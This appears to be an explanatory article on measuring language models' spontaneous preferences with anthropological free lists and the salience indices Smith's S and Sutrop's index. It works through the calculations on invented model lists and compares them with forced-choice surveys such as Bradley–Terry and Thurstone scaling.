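# Measuring a Language Model's Spontaneous Preferences with Free Lists and Salience Indices

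## Free lists, forced choices and how a model produces an answer

Free listing is a method from anthropology for finding out what people have in mind when they think of a category. The researcher names a category, such as animals or illnesses, and each respondent lists members of it in the order they come to mind, with no options to pick from. A salience index then gives each item a score, which is higher the more often and the earlier respondents name it. A researcher can give the same task to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, and ask it for favourites. Preference surveys of models often use forced choice instead, where the question supplies the options and the model has to pick one.

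The question "Which do you prefer, cats or dogs?" allows two answers, or three if the model declines, while "List your favourite animals" lets the model name any animal. For *AI loves octopuses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Sean Harrington asked 22 models an open question of this sort 113 times each. Of the 2,486 answers, 37% were octopus, 24% dolphin and 12% dog. Harrington also compared cats with dogs within those answers and found that seven models leaned towards cats and five towards dogs, though three of the cat wins rested on a single vote. A survey that offered these models only cats or dogs could not have shown how often they choose octopuses.

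People have reasons to care about a model's preferences, even if its choice of animal matters little in itself, because chatbots answer questions of taste as well as questions of fact. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give "What should I name my child?" as an example of a purely subjective request. They found strong, reproducible leanings when models compared baby names, numbers and fictional cities. A model that leans towards one name brings that leaning to far more parents than any one person could reach. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) cites earlier work in which writers with help from GPT-4 produced stories that were better and also more alike.

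Models also act, and their instructions don't always determine which of several acceptable actions they take. Researchers would like to know beforehand whether stable values decide the choice in those cases. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, runs a values dashboard for this purpose. Parikh reports that it uses forced choice and that models rank the world nearly identically. A more speculative reason to study preferences is AI welfare, because if a model has interests, what it favours is evidence about them. Favourites can also help researchers detect traits that may pass from a teacher model to a student model trained on text the teacher generated. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) looks for such traits with questions that call for one-word answers, such as "Which animal would you put first on a favorites list?"

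### The free-list task

Franjieh, Grandison and colleagues, in *Implementing free-listing*, describe free-listing as asking participants to list the members of a category, or domain, that the researcher specifies. One of their participants, who spoke the Vanuatu language Lewo, heard the word that marks a possession as food and responded with food, plate, fish, garden, chicken, chicken egg and dry coconut, in that order. A researcher drawing up options for the same domain could easily have left out plate and garden.

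Some researchers cap the number of items in a free list, while others let people continue until they can think of no more. In the Vanuatu work, respondents had three minutes per category, according to the University of Surrey's *Free Listing* page. People can write or speak their lists, but Franjieh and colleagues warn against mixing the two in one study, because respondents who write can see their earlier items, which may prompt new ones.

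A set of such lists shows each item's frequency, which is the share of lists that contain it, and its position in those lists. Frequent items tend to come early, but not always. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) had 365 Italian speakers list kinds of 187 everyday things. More people named oats than any other cereal, but wheat came top on a score that combines frequency with position. Ranking by frequency and ranking by this score gave the same top item for 77% of the 187 things, but the same top five in the same order for only 13.9%.

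Anthropologists read frequency and position as signs of salience, which is how readily an item comes to mind. Two indices combine them. Smith's S averages an item's relative position over all the lists, and Sutrop's index divides the share of lists naming the item by its mean position in them. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane (2017), in *AnthroTools*, a guide to software for analysing such data, describe salience as an item's "cognitive accessibility and/or importance". An item can come to mind easily without mattering much to the person who lists it, so the indices can be used to measure favour only if salience reflects importance.

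Accounts of free listing usually begin with A. Kimball Romney and Roy D'Andrade's 1964 study of English kin terms. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane cite it for the observation that items people list early are often the ones that many people list. Susan Weller and Romney's 1988 handbook presented free listing as a way to isolate and define a domain before studying it by other means. J. Jerome Smith published the salience index now named after him in 1993, and Urmas Sutrop published his in 2001, based on work on Estonian colour terms. Researchers have also collected lists of wildflowers, plants that treat intestinal worms, what people need for a good life, and what gods like and dislike. A related line of research, called "lexical availability", developed separately in France. According to an abstract in the Universidade do Minho's *Libro de resúmenes* (2025), it followed a 1951 request from the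 French education ministry for a basic vocabulary to help immigrants and the inhabitants of French-linked African territories learn French, and it continues today, mainly in Spanish.

Anthropologists value free listing mainly because it can reveal things they didn't expect. Franjieh and colleagues describe a study of colour words in Namibia, where Otjiherero speakers' lists included *girine*, a newly borrowed word for green that respondents used often. Researchers then ran further experiments on the word. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane write that the method's benefits include not forcing responses and being easy for people who struggle with rating scales.

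The results are also reasonably repeatable. Wagner, in *Free Listing Is a Reliable Method for Elucidating the Conceptual Structure*, compared five sets of lists about music, two of them from the same people, and found the most important terms in every set. The field's rule of thumb is that twenty to thirty respondents are enough. The data warrant more rigorous statistics than they usually get. Major-Smith and Purzycki, in *Modeling Uncertainty around Free-list Cultural Salience Scores*, observe that most of this research informally compares single figures without estimating their uncertainty. All of this evidence concerns human respondents.

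### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could follow the text so far. The software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example in which the text is "The dog chased" and the model's vocabulary has only three words. The model assigns *cat* a probability of 0.659, *ball* 0.242 and *car* 0.099, so about one draw in three will produce a word other than *cat*.

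A model produces an answer about favourites in the same way. After the words "My favourite animal is the", a real model assigns some probability to *octopus*, some to *dolphin*, and a little to thousands of other continuations. Each run is a new conversation that yields one list or one answer, drawn afresh from the model's probabilities, so runs can differ even though the model has not changed. The philosopher Schwitzgebel (2025) asked four models for their favourite animal ten times each, in a new chat every time. ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 answered octopus all ten times, while Gemini 3 answered octopus seven times and dolphin three times. A model that answers octopus ten times out of ten could still give other answers in later runs, since a model that gave *octopus* a probability of 0.9 would produce ten octopus answers in a row about a third of the time.

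When a model writes a list, each item becomes part of the text from which it computes the next, so the second animal depends on the first. A list that happens to open with an octopus may drift towards sea creatures. The model is always in the position of a respondent who writes the list down and can see the earlier items. Only an experiment could show how much this affects a ranking of favourites.

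How much the runs differ depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. In the toy case, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of *cat* to about 0.86 (the paper gives "approximately 0.90", but its own figures yield the lower number). Raising the temperature to 2 lowers the probability to about a half, though *cat* is still the most likely token at every setting. A low temperature can therefore make a slight tendency look unanimous across runs.

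The probabilities come from training, which has two broad phases. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Given the question "What is your favourite animal?", a base model continues the text as a web page might, perhaps with a child's answer or another question. The second phase, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, and continues with stages that reward replies that human raters or automatic scorers prefer.

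Post-training has a large effect on which answers models give. Parikh gave 105 models 96 short prompts, eight times each. Most prompts had the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." *Oak* made up 95% of the trees named. Lightly post-trained models strayed furthest from the common answers, and the major laboratories' heavily post-trained assistants stayed closest to them. In the three post-training pipelines with released intermediate versions, supervised fine-tuning was the largest single step towards the shared answers, and later stages changed little.

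It is less clear whether fine-tuning creates these leanings. Fortier and colleagues, whom Parikh cites, used some of the same released models and argue that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies something already present in the base model. This disagreement affects how to interpret a list of favourites. On one view, the list mostly reflects the example replies that a company chose for its assistant, and on the other, it reflects amplified patterns from internet text.

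Word frequency only partly explains which answer a model gives. Parikh found that the modal answer, the one that models gave most often, had the highest word frequency of any answer in only 14 of the 96 categories. *Potato* is a more frequent word than *carrot*, but models named it in only 4 of 828 vegetable answers and named *carrot* in 92%. A program drawing from the same answers in proportion to word frequency would have produced the modal answer 12% of the time on average, compared with the 63% that Parikh observed. Within most categories, more frequent words did get somewhat more answers. The results do not identify what else determines the modal answer. They also do not show that this other factor is a preference, since "Name a tree" is not a question about what the model likes.

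Companies that offer a model to the public usually place a system prompt before the user's first message. This is a block of instructions about the assistant's name, manner and duties, which the user may never see. The model computes its probabilities from this text too, so the system prompt can shift them. Parikh used no system prompt, and neither did Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026) in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI’s Platial Representations in Image Generation*, who ran the request "Generate an image of Vienna" in 30 separate sessions per model. Favourites collected through a company's app reflect both the model and the hidden instructions.

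### A working definition of spontaneous preference

Here, a spontaneous preference is what a model names when asked what it favours without being given options. "Spontaneous" refers only to the missing options, since the question still shapes the answer. The definition includes Schwitzgebel's octopuses but excludes Parikh's oaks, because a request to name a tree contains no evaluative word. It also excludes answers to "cats or dogs?", which asks for a preference but supplies the options.

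The same distinction applies to free lists. Asking a model for its favourites in a domain produces a favourites list, and asking about the same domain without an evaluative word produces a neutral list. If a model's two lists for animals were identical, there would be little reason to think that the word "favourite" had affected its answer.

The definition deliberately records only what the model names, and leaves open whether a preference in any fuller sense lies behind the answer. It does not require that the model would pick the octopus over the dolphin if offered both, act differently because of the octopus, or enjoy octopuses. Models often disclaim favourites before naming one. Schwitzgebel recalled, from chats no longer available to check, that Claude and Gemini typically began by explaining that language models do not really have favourites, then said octopus if they had to choose.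 The definition applies whether one takes the disclaimer as honest and the octopus as a courtesy, or takes the disclaimer as a phrase from post-training and the octopus as the better evidence.

### Studies that come close

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied Smith's S or Sutrop's index to a model's list of its favourites. The closest is an Italian study by Pedrotti and colleagues, who gave eight models the same 187 categories they had used to collect human lists, with five runs each. They ranked the models' answers by an availability score that uses both frequency and position, so the method is essentially free listing with a salience measure. But the lists were neutral (kinds of dog, kinds of hammer), the models were small or middling ones from 2024 or earlier, and the prompt included a worked example, which may have steered the answers.

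Other studies have used parts of this method. *Golden Gate Bridge, as Always?* (2026) had 11 models name members of 297 geographic categories and found that the same prototypical places recurred across models and temperatures. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) asked 34 models and 106 people to produce words beginning with a given letter, and no model matched the variability of the human answers. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) used the prompt "Please list 10 {OBJECT} for me" in eleven languages, for objects such as songs, heroes and mountains, and counted how many items belonged to the culture of the language, without scoring their order. Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2025), in *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms*, collected the words that models associate with other words, an open-response task with long-standing human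 norms for comparison.

Questions about favourites have mostly asked for a single answer, so Harrington's 2,486 responses and Schwitzgebel's forty give frequencies but no positions beyond the first. Blumer and colleagues report that when models both draw up a list of alternatives and rank it, the two stages interact in unexpected ways that may themselves drive the stated preference. Even specialists in lexical availability have so far proposed a different use for artificial intelligence, with the talk on it at their 2025 conference in Braga presenting it as a tool for sorting the words that people had listed. Any claim that a salience index would measure a model's favourites well is therefore an inference, partly from work on human lists and partly from model experiments with other aims.

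## How Smith's S and Sutrop's index are calculated

Smith's S and Sutrop's index each give every item in a set of lists a score between 0 and 1. They treat an item's position in the lists differently, so which animal ranks as a model's favourite sometimes depends on the index.

Researchers developed both formulas for lists from people, with one list per respondent. The arithmetic is the same when each list comes from a separate run of a model, so the formulas' mathematical properties still hold.

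### Smith's S

Smith's S starts with a score for each item within each list. If L is the number of items in the list and R is the item's position, counting the first item as 1, then

item score = (L − R + 1) / L

The first item always scores 1, the last scores 1/L, and the scores in between are evenly spaced. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane give the example of someone who lists 20 things that the word "dog" brings to mind. *Labrador* in third place would score 18/20, or 0.9, and *purple* in last place would score 1/20, or 0.05. An item missing from a list scores 0 for that list.

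Smith's S is the average of these scores over all N lists:

S = (1/N) × Σ (L − R + 1) / L

The sum runs over the lists that name the item, and L and R can differ between lists. Dividing the sum by the total number of lists makes Smith's S equal to the share of lists that name the item, multiplied by the item's average score in those lists. An item that few respondents name therefore has a low S even if they all name it early. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane show this with 20 invented lists of fruit. Peach has the highest average score in the lists that include it, 0.875, but only two lists do, so its S is 0.0875. Apple has an average score of 0.759 and appears in 15 lists, so its S is 0.569.

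Smith used the index with colleagues in a 1995 study of English colour terms and published a correction with Stephen Borgatti in 1997. Some sources still omit the "+ 1" from the formula. *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews*, for example, gives the item score as (L − R)/L. This lowers the score of every mention by 1/L, so the last item in a list scores 0, the same as an item that was never named. L and R are both 1 for a one-word answer, so every such answer would score 0, and a model that answered "octopus" in every run would appear to have no favourite.

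The error may be only in the printed formula. *Practical Guidance* directs readers to Anthropac, a free program, for the calculation. *Where there’s smoke, there’s fire*, a study of what health-care providers know about electronic cigarettes, used the same program and prints the formula with the "+ 1". But anyone who writes a script from the wrong formula will get wrong scores.

Researchers also need a rule for lists that repeat an item. One of Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane's invented respondents lists apple, apple and strawberry, so apple has scores of 1 and 0.67. Their software can keep the score of the first mention, average the two, or add them. Adding them gives 1.67, which is more than an item can score in one list, and the software then reports an error. Keeping the first mention is the simplest rule, and it suits a measure of how readily something comes to mind.

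### Sutrop's index

Sutrop's index needs three quantities. F is the number of lists that name the item, N is the total number of lists, and mP is the item's mean position in the lists that name it. The index is

F / (N × mP)

Sutrop's index is the share of lists that name an item, divided by the item's mean position in those lists. An animal that appears in 80 of 100 lists, in fourth place on average, scores 0.8 / 4, or 0.2. An item scores 1 only if it comes first in every list.

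The idea of using position as well as frequency is older than either index. According to Del Viva, Castellotti and Paramei (2023), in *The Italian colour lexicon in Tuscany*, Bolton suggested in 1978 that frequency alone was a poor guide to the salience of colour terms, and that researchers should also look at which terms tend to come near the start of a list. Sutrop combined the two in 2001. Smith's S already included frequency, sample size and position relative to list length, so the main change in Sutrop's formula is the removal of list length, L, though Bagli (2025), in *Color and other constructions*, writes that Sutrop's index resolved the shortcomings of earlier indices by including frequency, sample size and mean position.

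Supporters of Sutrop's index see this as its main advantage. Del Viva and colleagues say that the index is independent of list length, which lets them compare their results with those for other languages. The length of a person's list depends partly on how much time the researcher gives them and how much they know. A model's lists may differ in length because of the prompt, or because some models tend to write longer replies.

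The two indices are easy to confuse because Del Viva and colleagues use the letter S for Sutrop's index. A table of "S" values may therefore contain either measure, and scores from the two are not comparable.

### A worked example

Suppose that a researcher asks a model for its favourite animals in five separate runs, without saying how many to name, and gets these lists:

1. octopus, crow, dolphin, elephant
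2. octopus, dolphin, crow
3. crow, octopus, otter, dolphin, cat
4. octopus, elephant
5. dolphin, octopus, crow, otter

The table gives each animal's position and item score in the five lists, with a dash where the animal is absent.

| Animal | Positions | Item scores | Smith's S | F | mP | Sutrop's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| octopus | 1, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 0.8, 1, 0.75 | 0.91 | 5 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
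| crow | 2, 3, 1, –, 3 | 0.75, 0.33, 1, 0, 0.5 | 0.52 | 4 | 2.25 | 0.36 |
| dolphin | 3, 2, 4, –, 1 | 0.5, 0.67, 0.4, 0, 1 | 0.51 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.32 |
| otter | –, –, 3, –, 4 | 0, 0, 0.6, 0, 0.25 | 0.17 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.11 |
| elephant | 4, –, –, 2, – | 0.25, 0, 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 0.13 |
| cat | –, –, 5, –, – | 0, 0, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.04 | 1 | 5 | 0.04 |

Octopus comes first on both indices by a wide margin. Crow and dolphin have almost the same Smith's S, and five lists are far too few to tell which ranks higher. Major-Smith and Purzycki show how to estimate a range of uncertainty for such scores by resampling the lists.

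The two indices rank otter and elephant in opposite orders. Otter scores higher on Smith's S (0.17 to 0.15), and elephant scores higher on Sutrop's index (0.13 to 0.11). Each animal appears in two lists and comes last in a list of four, so the difference comes from their other mentions, where elephant is second in a list of two and otter is third in a list of five. Otter's mention scores higher on Smith's S (0.6 to 0.5) because otter came ahead of two other animals and elephant came ahead of none. Sutrop's index doesn't depend on list length, so elephant's second place counts for more than otter's third.

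Which of these is fairer depends on why the fourth list stopped after two animals. If the model named every animal it would call a favourite, being one of only two matters, and it seems wrong to lower elephant's score for coming last. If the model just wrote a short reply, we can't know how many other animals would have come after elephant. A researcher can't tell from the lists which of these happened, but can avoid the problem by asking for a fixed number of animals. Two animals that appear in equally many lists of the same length will always be in the same order on both indices.

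A recent variant of Smith's S handles list length differently, by rescaling each respondent's item scores to add up to 1 before averaging. Every respondent then contributes the same total, however many items they name. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* uses this variant on 399 people's lists of foods. In a list of four, the usual scores of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In a list of two, 1 and 0.5 become 0.67 and 0.33.

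On the five invented lists, this variant ranks elephant (0.087) above otter (0.060) and dolphin (0.213) above crow (0.200), while the standard Smith's S reverses both orders. The scores are also much lower. An item that comes first in every ten-item list gets 1 on the standard index and 0.18 on the rescaled one. In the Kiribati study, the measure is called Smith's S, so readers can't tell from the name alone which calculation a study used.

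### How much first place counts

Many questions about favourites call for a single answer, which makes L, R and mP all equal to 1. Both indices then reduce to F/N, the share of runs that name the item. They add nothing to a table of percentages unless the model names at least two things. For example, octopus made up 37% of the single answers Harrington collected from 22 models, so it would score 0.37 on either index.

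Smith's S and Sutrop's index can differ a great deal with longer lists. Suppose every list contains ten items and one item always appears in the same position. Its scores would be as follows.

| Position in every list | Smith's S | Sutrop's index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In a ten-item list, Smith's S falls by a tenth of a point with each step down. Sutrop's index falls by half a point from first place to second, but only by about a hundredth from ninth to tenth. The two indices agree at the top and bottom of the list and differ most around third place. Smith's S is never lower than Sutrop's index for any set of lists.

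The choice of index can therefore decide which item wins. For example, a model might put octopus first in 60% of its ten-item lists and leave it out of the rest, while putting dog second in all of them. Octopus scores 0.6 on both indices, while dog scores 0.9 on Smith's S and 0.5 on Sutrop's index. The model's favourite is therefore dog according to Smith's S and octopus according to Sutrop's index. To beat dog, octopus would have to come first in more than 90% of the lists on Smith's S, but in only just over half of them on Sutrop's index.

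Something similar happens with real data. For *Beauty, elegance, grace, and sexiness compared*, researchers asked people to write down words they associated with elegance. "Aesthetics" appeared in 28.7% of the lists, at a mean position of 5.09, and "grace" in 18%, at a mean position of 2.89. Grace scores higher on Sutrop's index, with 0.062 against 0.056 for aesthetics. The article doesn't report Smith's S, but treating every list as having the average length of 11.3 words gives a rough estimate of 0.18 for aesthetics and 0.15 for grace, which reverses the order. The real lists had from 2 to 20 words, so the exact scores would be somewhat different.

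An item's score on Sutrop's index can also fall when a model names the item more often. If octopus comes first in five of ten runs and is absent from the other five, its index is 0.5. If one of the other five lists had included octopus in tenth place, its mean position would go from 1 to 2.5, and its index would drop to 0.24. Smith's S would rise slightly, from 0.50 to 0.51, as one would expect after an extra mention.

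An extra mention lowers an item's score whenever its position is greater than mP × (2 + 1/F), or roughly twice the old average, where mP and F are the values before the extra mention. An item that usually comes first is especially vulnerable. In this example, even a mention in third place would have lowered the score.

Sutrop's index is only partly independent of list length. The formula doesn't contain L, but longer lists leave more room for late mentions, which raise mP. If the researcher had asked for five animals in each run, octopus would probably have kept its index of 0.5, because the list that named it tenth would have ended before reaching it.

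Smith's S depends on list length more directly. An item in third place scores 0.6 in a list of five and 0.8 in a list of ten, even if the first five items are identical. A model that writes long lists will therefore tend to score higher on its early items than a model that writes short ones. When comparing two models, asking both for the same number of items is safer than relying on either formula to correct for differences in list length.

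In *An Improved Measure of Cognitive Salience in Free Listing Tasks*, Robbins, Nolan and Chen (2017) proposed a third index, B′, to make such comparisons easier. B′ also combines frequency with position. They argue that it is better than earlier measures because its minimum is 0 and its maximum is 1, whatever the length of the lists or the number of respondents. They illustrate it with lists of foods from Marshall Islands migrants.

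Smith's S and Sutrop's index also stay between 0 and 1, so the advantage of B′ is presumably its fixed minimum. On Smith's S, the last item scores 0.5 in a two-item list but 0.1 in a ten-item list. A measure with a fixed minimum could give both items the same score. But B′ is still a single number, so the score alone doesn't show how much of it comes from frequency and how much from position.

### Sutrop's index in a study of colour words

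The Tuscan study by Del Viva and colleagues shows how Sutrop's index behaves with a large set of long lists. They asked 89 Tuscans in their twenties and early thirties to type as many colours as they knew in five minutes. The lists had between 15 and 58 terms, with an average of about 30, and contained 337 different terms in all. The researchers wanted to know which Italian colour words are basic, meaning that they belong to the core vocabulary that speakers use when they first describe a colour. Some of their results were:

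| Term | Speakers naming it | Mean position | Sutrop's index | Rank on the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *giallo* (yellow) | 85 | 4.86 | 0.197 | 1 |
| *rosso* (red) | 86 | 4.99 | 0.194 | 2 |
| *nero* (black) | 87 | 9.89 | 0.099 | 5 |
| *bianco* (white) | 83 | 12.14 | 0.077 | 9 |
| *azzurro* (medium blue) | 63 | 10.78 | 0.066 | 10 |
| *celeste* (light blue) | 65 | 12.52 | 0.058 | 13 |
| *fucsia* (fuchsia) | 73 | 14.45 | 0.057 | 14 |

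Black was the most frequent term but ranked only fifth on Sutrop's index, because people tended to name it after several other colours. Yellow scored twice as high, although two fewer people named it. The gap would be much smaller on Smith's S. If every list had 30 terms, yellow would score about 0.83 and black about 0.69. A reader who saw only Sutrop's figures might think black was a minor colour for these speakers, even though all but two of them named it.

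The highest score, for yellow, is only 0.197. Nearly everyone named yellow, but its mean position was almost five, so its index is about a fifth of the share of respondents who named it. Scores on Sutrop's index are usually low when lists are long, and a low score doesn't mean respondents disagreed.

Position did make a difference to the question about basic terms. More people named fuchsia than *azzurro* or *celeste*, the two lighter blues, but they named it later, so it ranks below both on the index. The top thirteen terms are therefore the eleven that researchers have long counted as basic, plus the two lighter blues, which earlier work had found to be basic for Tuscans. Fuchsia is just below them, and Del Viva and colleagues suggest that it may be turning into a basic term.

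The choice between the two indices may matter less when the aim is only to find the main items in a domain. Libertino, Ferraris and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of data from a free-listing study of menus*, found both useful for identifying the core menus among those listed by 200 women in Argentina. The example of the dog and the octopus suggests that a study of favourites needs more care, because the order of the top two or three items is often its main result.

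### Keeping frequency and position apart

Bimler and Uusküla (2021), in *Two Indices Are Better than One*, argue that a combined score leaves out useful information. Frequency and mean position are correlated, but imperfectly and not linearly. They recommend showing a scatterplot of frequency against mean position alongside the combined score, and give examples for colours, animals and body parts.

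Del Viva and colleagues drew such a plot for their 32 most salient terms, using logarithmic scales. Among the basic colours, frequency falls only slightly while mean position gets steadily later, from about 5 for yellow to about 15 for brown. The pattern bends near fuchsia, roughly where the basic terms end, and frequency then falls faster.

The study's table lists 96 terms, many more than the plot, and for some of them the mean position would be misleading alone. Cyan and grey have almost the same mean position, about 14, but 77 people named grey and only 15 named cyan. Mustard has an earlier mean position than white (11.6 against 12.1), but only five people named it, so its mean is weak evidence of how the other 84 speakers think of mustard.

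A scatterplot of frequency and mean position would separate items that a model lists rarely but early from items that it lists often but late. Suppose that a model puts octopus first in a fifth of its lists and omits it from the rest, and puts cat fifth in every list. Both animals score 0.2 on Sutrop's index. If the lists have ten items, Smith's S distinguishes them, with 0.2 for octopus and 0.6 for cat, but it can also give different animals the same score. An animal that comes first in 60% of these lists and is absent from the rest would also score 0.6. The scatterplot would show all three animals at different points.

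Bagli offers free code that calculates Sutrop's index and draws a bubble chart of frequency, mean position and the index together. The code also drops items that fewer than three respondents name, which can remove rare answers from a study of a model. Bagli used it on colour words listed by Italian ten-year-olds. *Viola*, the Italian for purple, came fifth in their Italian lists but eighth in an earlier study of adults, and Bagli suspects this was because one of the children was called Viola. A chart can show that a word came up early or often, but the researcher has to know the setting to explain why.

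Neither index uses information about which items appear near each other. Uusküla and Bimler (2016), in *From Listing Data to Semantic Maps*, point out that closely associated words tend to prompt each other and so appear close together. Their measure is the geometric mean of how many places apart two items are in each list that contains both. In the five invented lists, crow is 1, 2, 1 and 1 places from octopus, which gives 1.19. Dolphin is 2, 1, 2 and 1 places away, which gives 1.41. By this measure, crow is slightly closer to octopus than dolphin is, even though dolphins and octopuses both live in the sea.

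This could be useful for models, because each item that a model writes affects the next. If dolphin scored high mainly in lists where it came straight after octopus, its score might reflect that association more than the model's preference for dolphins. The measure alone couldn't prove this, but it could identify which items to check. Such an analysis may need only the order of the items. Libertino and colleagues also recorded when their respondents named each menu, and found that the time between two items measured association no better than their distance in the list.

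### Choosing an index for a model

The simplest way to find which single thing a model would name as its favourite is to measure the share of runs in which each item comes first. One-word answers give this share directly, so neither index is needed. For lists of several items, Sutrop's index is the better choice if first place should count heavily without the rest being ignored. Short lists are preferable, because in long ones a few late mentions can lower a leading item's score.

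Smith's S is better suited to finding what a model regularly includes among its favourites. It gives a high score to an animal that comes second or third in every list. The prompt should ask for a fixed number of items, because otherwise the scores depend partly on list length. If the lists already exist and vary in length, Sutrop's index is less affected, but a researcher should check whether the longer lists add late mentions.

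Researchers should choose an index before collecting data, because someone who calculates both and reports only one can sometimes choose which item ranks first. Publishing every item's frequency (F) and mean position (mP) also helps. When all the lists have the same length L, Smith's S equals (F/N) × (L + 1 − mP)/L, so readers can calculate both indices from those two figures and see whether the top item changes.

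## What forced-choice surveys of models measure

A salience index can score only the items that a model names. Forced-choice surveys supply the items, usually two at a time, and convert the model's choices into a scale. The scale ranks every item the researcher includes, even those the model would rarely name on its own. But the choices also depend on the order of the options, their labels and the wording of the question. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from experiments on models rather than people.

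### From pairs to a scale

The researcher chooses the items, then shows the model one pair at a time, such as dog and octopus, and tells it to reply with only "A" or "B". The researcher asks about each pair in both orders and in several wordings. Fifty items make 1,225 possible pairs, which become 9,800 questions with two orders and four wordings. Five hundred items make 124,750 pairs, so large surveys usually cover only a sample of them.

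The next step is to count wins. An animal's share of wins depends partly on its opponents, so researchers fit a statistical model that takes the opponents into account. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives each item i a positive strength π, and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = πi / (πi + πj)

Suppose octopus beats dog in 60 of 100 comparisons, and dog beats cat in 80 of 100. Strengths of 6 for octopus, 4 for dog and 1 for cat fit both results, since 6/(6 + 4) is 0.6 and 4/(4 + 1) is 0.8. They also predict that octopus would beat cat in about 86 of 100 comparisons, since 6/(6 + 1) is about 0.86, even if no question paired the two. Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 60, 40 and 10 would give the same predictions.

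Software finds the strengths by correcting them repeatedly. It can start every item at 1, then multiply each strength by the item's actual wins divided by the wins that the current strengths predict. If octopus won 146 of its 200 comparisons and the predicted number was 100, its strength would rise to 1.46 in the first round. The software repeats this step until the strengths barely change.

Thurstone's model, from 1927, treats an item's appeal as something that varies from one comparison to the next. Each item has a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the item with the higher draw wins:

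P(x beats y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. If every item has the same variance, the two models barely differ, and Thurstone's also predicts about 86 wins for octopus over cat. The models' predictions differ more when each item has its own variance, because an item with a large variance has less predictable results. If two means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the better item wins 84% of the time. Raising one variance to 3.5 lowers that to 69%.

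### Surveys of outcomes, tasks and films

The best-known survey of this kind, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), uses Thurstone's model. It showed 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 short outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" It usually repeated each question ten times, in both orders. A program chose new pairs in which the two outcomes seemed almost equally preferred or an outcome had rarely been compared.

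Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' choices were consistent with one another. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its choices form a cycle, and no ranking fits all three. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models' choices did so in less than 1%. A single scale also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. The researchers conclude that value systems emerge in models as they grow.

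The same method produced their most striking result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get this rate, they fitted a curve for each country relating the number of lives to the scale, then found the numbers at which two countries' curves reach the same point on it. The rate therefore describes a pattern in "A" or "B" answers about hypothetical events. A model could also take the question as asking which event would be better news, rather than whose lives matter more. As *do llms have desires* points out, paired choices also cannot show that a preference motivates a model's behaviour.

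Anthropic's model welfare team studied Claude Opus 4's preferences by having it choose between pairs of tasks. The clearest result was an aversion to harmful tasks, such as engineering a deadly virus. The model slightly preferred easier tasks and being free to write anything, and the subject of a task made no measurable difference. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were later tested on ten of the same tasks, plus the options "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". Both models ranked the same tasks above doing nothing, but their scores often differed in size.

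*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026) comes closer to a question about favourites, because films are a matter of taste and asteroids and viruses are not. The study used 200 films, of which 80 had only critical acclaim, 80 had only commercial success and 40 had both. Eight models each made 20,000 choices in reply to "Which of these two films do you prefer?" When a film with only acclaim was paired with one with only commercial success, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the acclaimed film 66% of the time and GPT-5.4 chose it 88% of the time. *Spirited Away* and *The Godfather* were among the highest-ranked films overall, and *Cars 2* was near the bottom.

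The film rankings were fairly repeatable. Jee and Shaw compared five rounds using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average ranged from 0.83 to 0.93 across models. Between 4% and 13% of film triples formed cycles (A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A), well below the 25% expected from coin flips. These models' film choices follow something stable, but repeatability alone can't show that it is a preference.

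### Position and labels

Mazeika and colleagues found that when models had to answer "A" or "B" and neither option stood out, GPT-4o often answered "A" whichever option came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". They interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when the question rules out a tie. Averaging the answers from both orders turns a constant "A" into an even split, and it gave scales that predicted held-out choices better. Averaging would also help if the letter bias had nothing to do with indifference, so the improvement doesn't prove their interpretation.

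Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, tested how models choose when they have no reason to prefer any option. They gave 59 model versions sets of options and told them that any choice was acceptable. Some of the options were meaningless codes, such as ZK, MP, RV and QT. One version of Cohere's Command model chose RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever it appeared in the list. Grok 3 chose whichever code came first in all 50 of its answers.

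Models chose unevenly among labels in 743 of the study's 1,053 label tests. This happened in 55% of tests with meaningless codes and 78% of tests with familiar words. In the 711 tests of position, models chose the first option too often in 266 and too rarely in 211, so a researcher can't correct for position by assuming that every model favours the first option.

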